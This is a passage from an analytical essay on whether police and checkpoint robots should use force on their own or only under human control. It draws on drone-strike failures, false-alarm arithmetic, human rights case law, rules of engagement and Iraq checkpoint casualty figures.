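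An American strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in February 2010 gives more direct evidence about judgement. A drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for hours and helped persuade commanders that the passengers were insurgents about to attack American troops nearby. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. The Army's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. When analysts watching the same video reported seeing children, the crew disputed it.

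The crew in Nevada were in no danger and had plenty of time to look, but they still showed something very like scenario fulfilment, perhaps partly because they wanted to protect the troops on the ground. The operators in Haiti were probably safe too when the Simon Pelé strike killed nine children. Being out of danger removes one reason to shoot too soon, but operators can still expect to see an enemy or be eager to attack.

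A few drone strikes that went badly are limited evidence about police robots, and they cannot show how often remote operators hold their fire when a person on the spot would have fired. A New York operator must stay at the scene and can talk to a barricaded man through the robot, so the operator has a better chance of learning that he has misjudged the man than a drone crew watching silent video. A useful experiment would present the same incidents to officers in the room and to operators at a screen, and compare how often each group wrongly fired.

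### Recognising civilians, surrender and intent

In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that robots' vision systems could not reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, especially when fighters wear ordinary clothes. Better cameras would not be enough, because the law contains no description of a civilian that programmers could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant, so soldiers have to use common sense to tell them apart.

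Sharkey also argued that recognising an object or a fighter is not enough to decide whether to shoot. He gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Software might correctly detect a rifle in a child's hands, but a person would also notice that the child was frightened and wonder who had given him the weapon.

Arkin could correctly reply that computer vision has improved greatly since 2012. That weakens Sharkey's complaint about sensors more than his complaint about common sense, because a robot still needs to know what the people in front of it are doing and why.

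Surrender illustrates the difficulty, because the same person can be a lawful target one moment and protected the next. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an inability to recognise surrender need not rule out an autonomous weapon if the target has little chance to surrender between launch and impact. An ordinary missile cannot recognise surrender either. The objection is more serious for a machine that operates for a long time without supervision, since its targets have many chances to surrender.

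A police or checkpoint robot is at the difficult end of this range. It might spend hours facing the same person, usually with the aim of getting them to surrender. Police want most armed standoffs to end that way, so a robot that didn't recognize a surrender would fail at its main task.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, although he still finds something wrong with it. The practical case is easiest to make in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, and harder to make for a city street or a market.

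In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro accepted that engineers might build a police robot that recognises raised hands. He thought it would be much harder to build one that could apply the legal rules on force. Those rules require an officer to judge how a situation is likely to develop and whether force is needed at all. Asaro called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people.

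At a traffic stop, an officer orders a driver to show his hands, and the driver reaches towards the glove compartment. He may be getting his documents or reaching for a gun. If he is deaf, he may not have heard the order. A human officer can step back, repeat the order or ask what he is reaching for. A robot could do these things too, but it would have to understand the answer and know that frightened people often obey slowly or do the wrong thing. Officers also misjudge drivers, and a robot would have the advantage of being able to wait for the driver's hand to come back into view.

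### Why policing is harder than combat

In a conventional war, a machine can look for enemy uniforms. A soldier who sees one usually knows he may attack the wearer, unless the wearer is wounded or surrendering. Uniforms are much less help to an occupying army facing guerrillas, which is why Sharkey stressed fighters in ordinary clothes.

Under law-enforcement rules, whether a police officer may use force against someone depends on what that person is doing and whether anything short of force would stop him. No uniform identifies such a person. A suspect known to have killed someone may pose no threat at that moment. A man with a knife may be a chef walking to work, or he may be threatening only himself. Where people may lawfully carry guns, even a perfect gun detector would flag people who have done nothing wrong.

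A robot would therefore have to judge at least three things correctly: what the object is, what the person means to do with it, and whether there is still time to talk or use a lesser form of force. Progress on identifying objects is weak evidence of progress on the other two.

### What current AI can recognise

The study by Zhou and colleagues shows both progress and the remaining gap. The researchers worked with six police agencies and built software that uses a vision and language model to search video from several patrol robots at once. They listed 38 events that matter to police, drawing partly on 13,234 campus crime records, and left out events that a camera could not detect or that would be impractical to stage. They used a ground robot to film 22 actors in ten daytime and ten night-time patrols.

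The software outperformed Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, by 6% in the daytime and 23% at night. These figures compare F1 scores, which rise when a system finds more real events and fall when it raises more false alarms. Nine public safety professionals who then tried the tool said it sped up investigations and reduced the work of watching video, but they worried about false alarms and privacy.

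A police chief cannot tell from a model's gain over another model how many of its alarms will be false on his streets. The actors also performed recognisable events, whereas real people do many things that are hard to classify. Zhou and colleagues note that models trained on fixed cameras perform poorly on video from moving robots, and that what counts as abnormal depends on the context. These weaknesses may be tolerable in a tool that suggests which video an officer should watch, but a model that could fire a weapon would need much stronger evidence.

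Confident software can also be easy to fool. When Colledanchise replaced a real fire extinguisher with a printed picture of one, a commercial image recognition service labelled the picture a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. Current models may do better on that test, but people facing police robots would have a strong reason to find new tricks.

A false alarm can be dangerous even if the machine has no weapon. In October 2025, an AI gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a 16-year-old pupil's crisp packet as a firearm. BBC News reported that armed police handcuffed and searched him, although the school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert. Both the software's error and the failure to tell everyone about the cancellation were serious.

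Errors may also fall more heavily on some groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that, when comparing two photographs, many of them wrongly matched Asian and Black faces between 10 and 100 times as often as white ones, though the gap varied a lot between algorithms. These figures do not apply directly to police robots, because the test is old and matching faces is a different task from detecting threats. They are still a good reason to require separate error rates for each group before anyone deploys a police robot.

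Race can influence human officers too. Correll and colleagues (2007), in *Across the Thin Blue Line*, had police officers and members of the public play a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Both groups reacted faster when the target fitted racial stereotypes, but the officers made better decisions than the public, and race affected their decisions less. A fair test of a robot would give it and trained officers the same scenes and compare their mistakes for targets of each race.

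### A checkpoint with 10,000 people

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people pass through a checkpoint, 10 of them are attackers, and the detector flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10 attackers and about 100 harmless people, so only about 1 in 11 of the people it flags will be an attacker.

The system is useful if officers respond to a flag by asking a few questions. Questioning 110 people for five minutes each takes about nine hours of officers' time, compared with more than 800 hours to question everybody. The 100 harmless people lose only a few minutes, as long as the officers are polite and do not assume that the machine is right.

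If a robot shoots everyone the system flags, it kills about 100 innocent people to stop 10 attackers, so calling the system "99% accurate" would be true but misleading.

If designers cut the share of harmless people the system flags from 1% to 0.1%, about half of those flagged would still be innocent. For 99 out of every 100 flagged people to be attackers, the system could flag no more than about one harmless person in 100,000. On most days at most checkpoints there are no attackers, so everyone the system flags is innocent.

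A second check helps a lot if it uses different information. An independent test with the same error rates would leave about 10 attackers and one harmless person flagged. But a second camera program may make the same mistake as the first, such as identifying a tripod as a rifle. A conversation or a search is more likely to catch that mistake. Even one innocent death for every ten attackers would be far too many if the police could have stopped and searched the person instead.

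Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 1,000 of the harmless people belong to a minority, and the system wrongly flags 5.5% of them but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, but 55 of the 100 people wrongly flagged belong to the minority, which makes up a tenth of the crowd. This would be unfair and likely to cause resentment even if the people flagged were only questioned, and if they were shot, the minority would suffer more than half of the wrongful deaths.

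Putting a human in the loop does not automatically solve this. An officer who sees ten false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all, while another may trust the machine and approve a shot he would not have taken himself. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry, recommends that operators should be able to trace, understand and predict how a system reaches its decisions. At the checkpoint, the system would have to show the officer the object that triggered the flag, not just a red box around a person, so that he can check it.

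### The Redmond replicas

A machine can help people tell who is a threat without using force itself. In the Redmond incident described earlier, a drone's camera showed that three teenagers' "rifles" were airsoft replicas. Drones there reach the scene before officers on more than 80% of flights, according to Spider's Web, so officers can often plan their approach around what the camera shows.

Getting such information to officers in time can matter a great deal. In Cleveland in 2014, a 911 caller said that a person with a gun in a park was probably a juvenile and that the gun was probably fake. The dispatcher did not pass this on, and an officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. A drone overhead might have given the officer a reason to stop further away and take more time.

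Redmond is a single success, and nobody can know whether the officers would otherwise have fired. Colledanchise imagined a contrasting scenario in which police send a drone into an abandoned building where people are playing airsoft. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. Both drones come across harmless people with realistic toy guns, but the one in Redmond only had a camera, so a mistake about the guns could still have been corrected before anyone was hurt.

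Drone video can also make things worse. If an operator mistakes a replica for a real rifle and tells officers so, the officers will arrive more frightened than if they had heard nothing. Operators should therefore report what they can see and how sure they are, for example "a long black object, possibly a rifle", so that officers remain aware it could be a toy.

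## Does the law let a machine use force on a person outside combat?

Letting a robot use force by itself might be unlawful even if it recognised threats as reliably as a good police officer. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapon systems, so lawyers have to work out how the general rules on force apply to them. Most have done this only for war. The few who have studied policing tend to conclude that human rights law rarely if ever allows a machine to decide alone to hurt someone. Some of their objections are that machines would judge badly, which better technology might fix, but others would apply even to a machine that judged well.

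### Heyns's case against autonomous police weapons

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons are harder to justify in policing than in war. He meant weapons without meaningful human control. Lawyers disagree about exactly what such control involves, but it roughly requires a person to understand each use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it.

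His argument starts from the police's duty to protect the public. A police officer has to protect everyone present, including, as far as possible, the man with the knife. A soldier in battle owes no such protection to the enemy fighters he attacks.

Heyns then argues that somebody has to judge each threat when it arises, because human rights law ties force to what a person is doing at the time. He thinks this requires more personal involvement than decisions in combat do. Maya Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, quotes his objection that with software, the decision is made "in advance, on the basis of hypotheticals", when no emergency forces anyone to make it. Suppose a programmer instructs a robot to shoot anyone who runs at another person with a blade. She makes that decision when nobody is in danger, about people she has never seen, and the robot could shoot an actor in a street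 play as a result.

This part of the argument is weaker against newer AI than against software that follows written rules. A model that interprets live video does assess the person in front of it, and it might recognise a street play that no programmer had anticipated. Heyns would then have to say that a machine's assessment, however well it fits the situation, is not the kind of judgement the law requires.

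Heyns's argument from dignity is roughly that if a machine decides to kill a man, no human being has considered whether this particular man should die. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he called the question of whether machines may make such decisions "an overriding consideration". If they may not, he argued, it does not matter how competent they are. He later wrote that the same issue arises when the force is not lethal.

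Heyns concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He thought machines with some autonomy could extend what people can do, as long as people keep meaningful control. But he thought the law should then hold those people to a higher standard, because they have more control over the force they use.

### Force against individuals, not categories

Brehm, then a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, made the demand for a fresh judgement more precise. She argues that officials must "individuate" force, meaning they must justify each use by what a particular person is doing in the circumstances at that moment. This requirement rules out almost all targeting by category.

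On Brehm's reading, a prison sentry gun that shoots any convicted murderer who climbs the wall would be unlawful even if it never misidentified anyone. The climber might not be threatening anybody, and guards may not kill him just to stop him from escaping. The fault is in the instruction to shoot, so better recognition software would not fix it.

Rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the ceasefire line in Cyprus support Brehm. One concerned a Cypriot guard who was killed after crossing the line to greet his Turkish counterpart. She concludes from these cases that officials must judge whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even if the person wears an enemy uniform, may be armed or has ignored a warning. A similar rule protects prisoners of war. According to a leading commentary on the Geneva Convention that covers them, guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner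 crosses a marked "death line".

Brehm concludes that a person must be continuously, actively and personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. In combat she would accept frequent rather than continuous control, as long as it covers each attack. An officer who operates a robot remotely can meet her stricter standard. So can an officer in the loop, provided he really weighs each case before approving the shot. An officer on the loop probably could not, since he can leave the stop button unpressed without judging that force is necessary.

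Brehm leaves open one possible exception, which Heyns had raised. A hostage-taker may show himself for a fraction of a second, too briefly for a human marksman to react. Police could decide to shoot that one man, direct a system at him and supervise it constantly, leaving it only to time the shot. Brehm would want a guarantee, which would be hard to give, that the system could not mistake someone else for him, such as a brother or a hostage forced to hold a gun.

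Brehm's argument also covers less-lethal weapons. Manufacturers have advertised patrol robots that "intercept" intruders, and in one demonstration a robot called Scout disabled an intruder with pepper spray after he refused to obey its controller. Holding someone even briefly can count as depriving him of liberty, and the legal duties that follow depend on how long it lasts and how it affects him. Brehm therefore wants the same individual control whatever the weapon. She mentions a passenger whom border officials in Azerbaijan held at an airport because of a database error, which an official was there to correct in time.

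### Gibraltar and the East German border

The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on an autonomous police robot, so lawyers have to argue from cases about people and simpler weapons.

*McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb and could detonate it by pressing a button, but the three were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car held no bomb. The European Court of Human Rights did not blame the soldiers, who honestly believed, for good reason, that they had to shoot to save lives. But it held by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that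 their intelligence was wrong. The Court also criticised the soldiers' training, which had taught them to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

For a shooting by a sentry robot, *McCann* means that judges would also examine who put the robot there, what assumptions they built into it and whether they had planned for errors. Setting a robot to treat anyone in a certain area as an attacker would repeat the mistake made in Gibraltar.

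Under *McCann*, soldiers can escape blame if they hold an honest and reasonable belief that turns out to be false. The Court has not had to decide how this test applies to a robot, which has no honest belief in the ordinary sense. Judges might ask instead what the people who deployed it believed, but those people may have had no belief about the person it shot.

After reunification, German courts convicted three former East German leaders over the deaths of people who had tried to flee across the border. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the men complained that Germany was punishing them for acts that East German law had allowed. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the complaint.

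The Court found that relying on the mines and automatic-fire systems along the border, and on orders to "annihilate" anyone who tried to cross, flagrantly infringed fundamental rights. The force could not have been absolutely necessary, because the killings did not serve to protect anyone from violence, make a lawful arrest or put down a riot. According to Brehm, the devices that many people took for automatic guns were fragmentation mines, mounted on the fence and triggered by a tripwire.

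The judgment is a limited guide to sentry robots, because the Court was deciding whether the convictions were lawful, and it condemned a whole policy of killing people who wanted to leave, whether a guard or a mine killed them. A modern sentry robot could be far more selective than a tripwire, so its owner could argue that the Court's objection to "indiscriminate" effects does not apply. But the Court also objected to categorical orders, and that objection would still apply if the robot had instructions to shoot everyone who crossed. Brehm adds that stopping illegal immigration or guarding a warehouse could hardly justify an automated killing zone. East Germany also had fences and warning signs, so these would not make such a zone lawful by themselves.

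The Court has not ruled out automatic weapons. In 2006 it considered the case of Erkan Erol, a boy who lost a leg after following his sheep into a minefield around a Turkish security post. The judges accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces, but still found that Turkey had violated his right to life, because a fence and some signs were clearly not enough to keep people out of part of the village's grazing land. Brehm takes this to mean that anyone using such a weapon must effectively keep everyone they may not lawfully kill out of its reach. This might be possible at a remote base, but not for a police force in a city.

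### What Human Rights Watch added in 2025

Human Rights Watch argued in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. Its later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), adds threats to peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Human Rights Watch writes as an advocate, having helped to found the campaign for a treaty against these weapons.

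Human Rights Watch's argument about assembly matters most for policing. Officers facing a crowd must distinguish people who throw stones from those standing near them, and they may use force to break up a gathering only in exceptional circumstances. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could make these distinctions. It also expects that people would stay away from protests if they thought armed robots might be there. That prediction is plausible, especially under a government that already attacks protesters.

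The organisation worries that biased training data would lead a system to discriminate in whom it targets, and that an operator who did not understand how the system worked could not correct it in time. One result would be uneven false-alarm rates, like those in the checkpoint example.

The privacy argument concerns the information collected before a machine uses force. Human Rights Watch expects that developing and running these systems would require mass surveillance. In *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, Andrea Spagnolo (2017) had already pointed out that a machine should know as much as possible about the scene and the people in it to avoid killing the wrong person, but that collecting this information may violate their privacy.

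Human Rights Watch also bases its argument about the right to life on how people may behave in front of a robot. They may, for instance, panic or not know what to do, and the robot may wrongly classify this as a threat. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, recommended that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapons, but doesn't rule out that someone could meet it.

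Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine could ever interpret people as well as a person can. This forecast about technology is a weak basis for a permanent ban. The organisation seems to recognise this, since it says that the problem of dignity would remain even if engineers built such a machine.

### Would better results justify autonomous force?

Some lawyers think the number of people hurt is what matters. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports the view of Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, that autonomous weapons may be able to protect human rights in combat better than soldiers do now. The argument can be extended to policing, since human officers do not guarantee the right to life. Heyns (2014), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, cited an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about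 one in 25 violent deaths, although some of these killings were lawful.

If police officers in a large city wrongly killed ten people a year and robots would wrongly kill four, the city would be accepting six more wrongful deaths a year by refusing the robots in order to keep human judgement. This is awkward for Heyns because he starts from a duty to protect the public, which seems to favour whatever protects the public best.

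Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity forbid fully autonomous weapons even in such a case. He drew partly on the African human rights system, which emphasises living with dignity as well as staying alive. On this view, the right to life covers how the state decides to use force against you as well as whether it keeps you reasonably safe. A supporter of robots can reply that the six people who would die under human policing also have a right to life, and that a more dignified decision is not worth much to them.

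Nobody has shown that autonomous police weapons would produce such results. They would also have to do better than remotely operated robots. If remote operation reduced the ten deaths to four, the case for autonomy would largely disappear.

Critics of the argument from dignity object that if it is wrong to kill someone unless a person has considered him individually, then artillery and landmines are wrong for the same reason, and so perhaps is much of modern war. Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviewed the debate and concluded that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but so can other weapons and technologies. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has so many meanings.

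This criticism is stronger for war than for policing. Human rights law already forbids police to use most weapons that kill anonymously, so forbidding them autonomous weapons would be consistent with that. But the critics can also argue that a frightened officer who fires within half a second has hardly considered the other person's worth either. A defender of Heyns could answer that the officer was at least capable of considering it and is legally expected to try. The cases do not settle the moral question of whether that difference matters to the person he shoots.

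In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Dan Saxon (2016) accepts that autonomous weapons may one day be able to meet the requirements of human rights law, but he thinks that using them regularly in police work that involves weighing complex values would violate human dignity. He prefers "co-active" design, in which people and machines work together and depend on each other.

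Spagnolo asks what states would owe people if these weapons came into use, leaving aside whether to ban them. For systems with a human in or on the loop, he applies a test from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), under which a state is responsible if it knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. An operator who saw such a risk would have to stop the machine. If nobody was in or on the loop, the state would have to monitor its machines constantly to prevent malfunctions. In either case, the law on using these weapons would have to be public, make the government's actions predictable and contain safeguards against abuse.

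Governments could act on Spagnolo's approach before any treaty exists. But *Osman* was about whether police should have prevented a shooting by a private person. When the state's own robot is about to shoot, the stricter rule that force must be absolutely necessary also applies. Spagnolo doubts that robots can judge necessity and proportionality. He adds that even if a government fully disclosed its algorithm, a victim's relatives might not be able to understand the explanation.

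### The "reasonable officer" in American law

American courts use a different test, based on the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose when a Memphis officer shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

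*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general standard. Police had injured a diabetic man after an officer saw him hurry out of a shop and became suspicious. The Court told judges to ask how a reasonable officer on the scene would have acted, without hindsight, and to allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a Texas officer stepped onto the sill of a car as it began to move and shot the driver. Lower courts had considered only the moment when the officer was clinging to the car. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and required judges to look at everything relevant, including what happened before the shot. It did not decide whether creating the danger himself counts against an officer.

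In 2016 the law professor Elizabeth Joh asked what a "reasonable officer" means when the officer is not in danger. Judges give police some leeway because they may have to act quickly to save their own lives. Someone operating a robot from a van does not face that risk. If a suspect points a gun at the robot, he threatens only equipment, and it is hard to see why shooting him would be reasonable. If he points it at a hostage, lethal force may still be justified. Robots should therefore reduce the number of shootings that count as lawful, if judges consider where the operator was rather than imagine an officer in the robot's place. *Barnes* supports this approach by allowing courts to consider that the police had a robot and time to wait.

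An autonomous robot fits the American test even less well. Nobody would have decided to fire at that moment, so a court would have no officer's view of the scene to assess. It would probably have to ask instead whether it was reasonable to deploy the robot at all.

### Which objections apply to remotely operated robots?

Brehm concludes, much as Joh's question suggests, that if a sentry robot removes the danger to guards, it also removes one of the main justifications for deadly force. The same is true when an operator controls the robot, so replacing autonomy with remote control does not resolve every legal objection.

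| Objection | Autonomous weapon system | Remotely operated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody judges the particular threat | Applies | Does not apply if the operator can see and hear enough |
| No human being considers the person before using force | Applies | Does not apply, though distance may make the operator care less |
| Force follows a category, not a person's conduct | Applies to most designs | Applies only if the operator has orders of that kind |
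| Bad planning or false information leads to a killing | Applies | Applies |
| No officer is in danger, so lethal force is harder to justify | Applies | Applies |
| The machine's cameras intrude on privacy | Applies | Applies |
| Armed machines frighten people away from protests | Applies | Applies |

Common Dreams (2014) reported that in October 2014 Heyns questioned whether remote-controlled weapons should be as readily acceptable in policing as in armed conflict. He worried that responsibility would become less clear when officers are less personally involved. Like the ICRC, he warned against relying on the label "less lethal".

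The strikes in Haiti show that an operator's control does not make force lawful, since the operators could have judged each person individually but apparently often did not.

The Dallas case is harder. The objections to machines that decide for themselves do not apply, and police had strong grounds to think that Micah Johnson would kill again. But he was cornered, and police could use the robot without putting an officer near him. A court following *McCann* would ask whether police could have kept waiting and whether they had considered sending the robot in with something less deadly than a bomb.

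## How would rules of engagement differ for robots?

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, against whom and by what steps soldiers may use force. Soldiers rely on them when they have no time to work out what the law allows, as when a car speeds towards a checkpoint. The rules are written for guards who have their own lives to protect. A robot has no life to protect, so an army that gave its robots the same rules would authorise a good deal of force that protects nobody.

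### What the rules contain

Armies keep most of their real rules secret. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides unclassified, numbered rules that any state can select and fill in to draft its own. One rule, for example, forbids troops to use force to protect outsiders, while another permits even deadly force to protect a group that the drafters name. Other rules cover warning shots, searches, property and crowds. A senior commander can also hold a rule in reserve until he decides to activate it. Commanders lower down may tighten the rules but not loosen them.

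If the rules do not mention an action, troops must assume they may not take it. Self-defence is the exception, because soldiers keep that right unless a rule specifically limits it. The right covers an attack under way, which the handbook calls a hostile act, and an imminent one, which it calls hostile intent. To identify hostile intent, soldiers must judge that someone is able to attack and intends to. Aiming a weapon or ignoring a warning may be a sign of it, but the handbook says no checklist can settle the question.

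The handbook also sets out a typical escalation of force. At the gate of a base, it might go like this:

1. A guard stands where everyone can see him (presence).
2. He tells a man walking towards him to stop (warning).
3. He raises his rifle (show of force).
4. He pushes the man back or uses a baton (physical and less-lethal force).
5. He shoots, if the man is about to kill someone (lethal force).

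The guard does not have to go through every step. He should use the least harmful option that will work, and he may go straight to his rifle if there is no time for anything else. The early steps are meant to gain time and make the later ones unnecessary. They also help him judge intent, since a man who stops when told to is probably not attacking.

*The Use of Weapons in Peace Operations* (White, 2012) describes the pocket card that the UN issued to its soldiers in Sudan in 2005. Before opening fire, soldiers had to give a final warning at least three times, in Arabic or English, and, if there was time, wait for an order from the commander on the scene. They could use deadly force to defend themselves, other UN staff, civilians in imminent danger and certain UN property, but not just to stop someone forcing his way through a checkpoint.

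### Checkpoint shootings in Iraq

American troops in Iraq had an escalation procedure for cars that came too close. They began with horns, lights and flares, then fired warning shots, then shot at the tyres and engine, and aimed at the driver only as a last resort.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) used leaked military logs to count 13,963 incidents at checkpoints and around convoys between 2004 and 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but 832 people died, including 120 insurgents and 681 civilians, at least 30 of them children. Al Jazeera counted 680 civilian deaths in the same logs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WikiLeaks documents give Iraqis a fuller picture of war* (2010).

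Many warnings failed because the driver did not notice or understand them. In September 2008 soldiers killed an elderly man in a pickup truck after shouting, waving, showing their weapons and firing warning shots. He had cataracts and bad brakes. In Ramadi in June 2005, Marines opened fire at about 100 metres on a car travelling at at least 40 miles an hour, killing seven of the 11 civilians inside, including two children. A car at that speed covers 100 metres in five or six seconds, which leaves little time to go through the steps of escalation.

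Ricochets from warning shots hurt more than 300 civilians, according to *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths* (2010), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by IslamWeb. The report adds that soldiers may have recorded some badly aimed shots as ricochets.

Soldiers also read too much into ordinary driving. Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*, reports that at one point coalition soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq killed or wounded an average of one civilian a day. His study drew on 154 declassified incident reports. Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, says that driving too fast or swaying into the wrong lane could be enough to make a driver look hostile.

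But some of the cars were bombs. In March 2006 a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle that turned out to be full of explosives. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second-ranking American general in Iraq, said many people would have died if the soldiers had not reacted as they did.

Chiarelli still wanted fewer shootings, partly because he thought each one created more insurgents. Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) describes what commanders tried that spring. One brigade commander asked for signs, cones and spike mats well up the road, and officials tested lasers to get drivers' attention. Chiarelli asked gunners to count the people in each vehicle, because suicide bombers nearly always drove alone. He insisted that he was only giving soldiers more tools and information, not changing the rules of engagement.

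| Period | Civilian casualties | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 22 killed | Logs, counted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| 2005 | Nearly 300 killed | Logs, counted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| 2005 | About 350 killed, or seven a week | US military |
| January 2006 | Four killed a week | US military |
| Five months to June 2006 | 73 killed, or about 3.5 a week | Logs, counted by Al Jazeera |
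| June 2006 | One killed a week | US military |
| Year to July 2007 | 429 killed or wounded | US Army |
| Same year | 567 killed or wounded | Logs, counted by Al Jazeera |
| May 2006 to December 2009 | 320 killed | Logs, counted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |

The weekly military figures come from a briefing document that Macdonald (2006) reported for Reuters. Al Jazeera used an average of 3.5 deaths a week to dispute the military's claim of one a week. The military's figure was for June and Al Jazeera's covered the months before it, so the two are not quite comparable. A steady fall from four a week to one would average about 2.5, so the military probably undercounted, but by less than Al Jazeera suggests.

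By the Bureau's count, civilian deaths fell from about 25 a month in 2005 to about seven a month from May 2006 onwards. The timing suggests the new procedures helped. But casualties rose again when the United States sent more troops in 2007, according to Democracy Now!'s *429 Iraqis Killed, Wounded at U.S. Checkpoints in Past Year* (2007). Incidents more than halved in 2008, but this is weak evidence for the procedures, because the fall was partly due to Iraqi forces taking over many checkpoints, and American logs rarely recorded shootings by Iraqi forces.

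Most of these changes gave soldiers more time and better information before they had to decide. Even an unarmed robot further up the road could do the same.

### What may a robot defend?

Fear of dying explains many of the Iraq shootings. An American government contractor who had seen a suicide bomber kill a colleague gave the reasoning in the Los Angeles Times' *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*: "I'd rather be tried by 12 than carried by six." Arkin expects a robot at the barrier to hold fire for longer because it does not face that choice.

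The law gives a robot no right to protect itself. In American law a robot is property, as *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains, and a person who reasonably believes that one is about to hurt him may destroy it in self-defence. The paper is about unarmed civilian machines such as delivery robots. A court might take a different view of someone who smashed a police robot during a lawful arrest, but nobody could justify shooting that person just to save the machine.

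If the rules don't cover a situation, a soldier can still use force in self-defence, but a robot has no right of self-defence. Its operator does, but that right is of little use if he is sitting safely in a van. The rules therefore have to state some other justification for every use of force by a robot.

Defence of others is the strongest remaining justification for a robot to use force. If a gunman fires on people queuing at a checkpoint, the robot's operator has as much reason to stop him as a soldier would. The rules should specify whom the robot may protect. Some states do not let their troops use deadly force to defend foreigners, so two identical robots in the same UN mission might need different rules, depending on which country's soldiers operated them.

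**Defence of the mission** is harder to define. In February 2017 about 300 fighters in the Central African Republic crossed a line the UN had drawn around the town of Bambari. A UN attack helicopter fired a warning shot and then destroyed four of their trucks, which ended the advance, as Dorn and Langille recount. The mission was to protect the townspeople, so defending it also meant defending lives. But the Sudan card allowed deadly force against anyone who tried to restrict the UN's freedom of movement, which White thinks went further than human rights law permits. A crowd that sits down in front of a patrol robot restricts its movement without endangering anyone, so a robot's rules should not allow deadly force for the mission unless somebody's life depends on it.

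Lawyers disagree about when deadly force is justified in **defence of property**. Christopher Penny, whose argument White discusses, would allow it to protect UN weapons, because a thief could kill people with them. He would sometimes allow it to protect fuel too, if losing the fuel would put lives at risk. White rejects the argument about fuel. He would allow deadly force to protect weapons only when it was necessary to protect people's lives or as part of suppressing a riot or insurrection.

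A camera robot is ordinary property, so nobody may kill to protect it. A robot with a loaded gun is more like a weapons depot, because whoever captures it might use the gun on someone. Arming a robot can therefore create a reason to use lethal force. Engineers could remove most of that reason by building a gun that locks itself when somebody tampers with the robot.

### A car that may be an attack

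Suppose a car is approaching a barrier and will not stop. If it is an attack and the guards hold fire, D people will die. If it is harmless and the guards fire, they will kill the K people in the car. Let p be the probability that it is an attack.

Holding fire costs pD lives on average, and firing costs (1 − p)K. This assumes that shooting always stops an attack, and it does not count the attacker's own life. Firing saves lives on average only if pD is greater than (1 − p)K, which rearranges to:

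p > K / (D + K)

With two people in the car, K is 2, and the threshold depends on who is at the barrier.

| Whom an attack would kill | D | Probability of attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four soldiers | 4 | More than 1/3 |
| One bystander | 1 | More than 2/3 |
| Nobody (only a robot is there) | 0 | More than 1, which is impossible |

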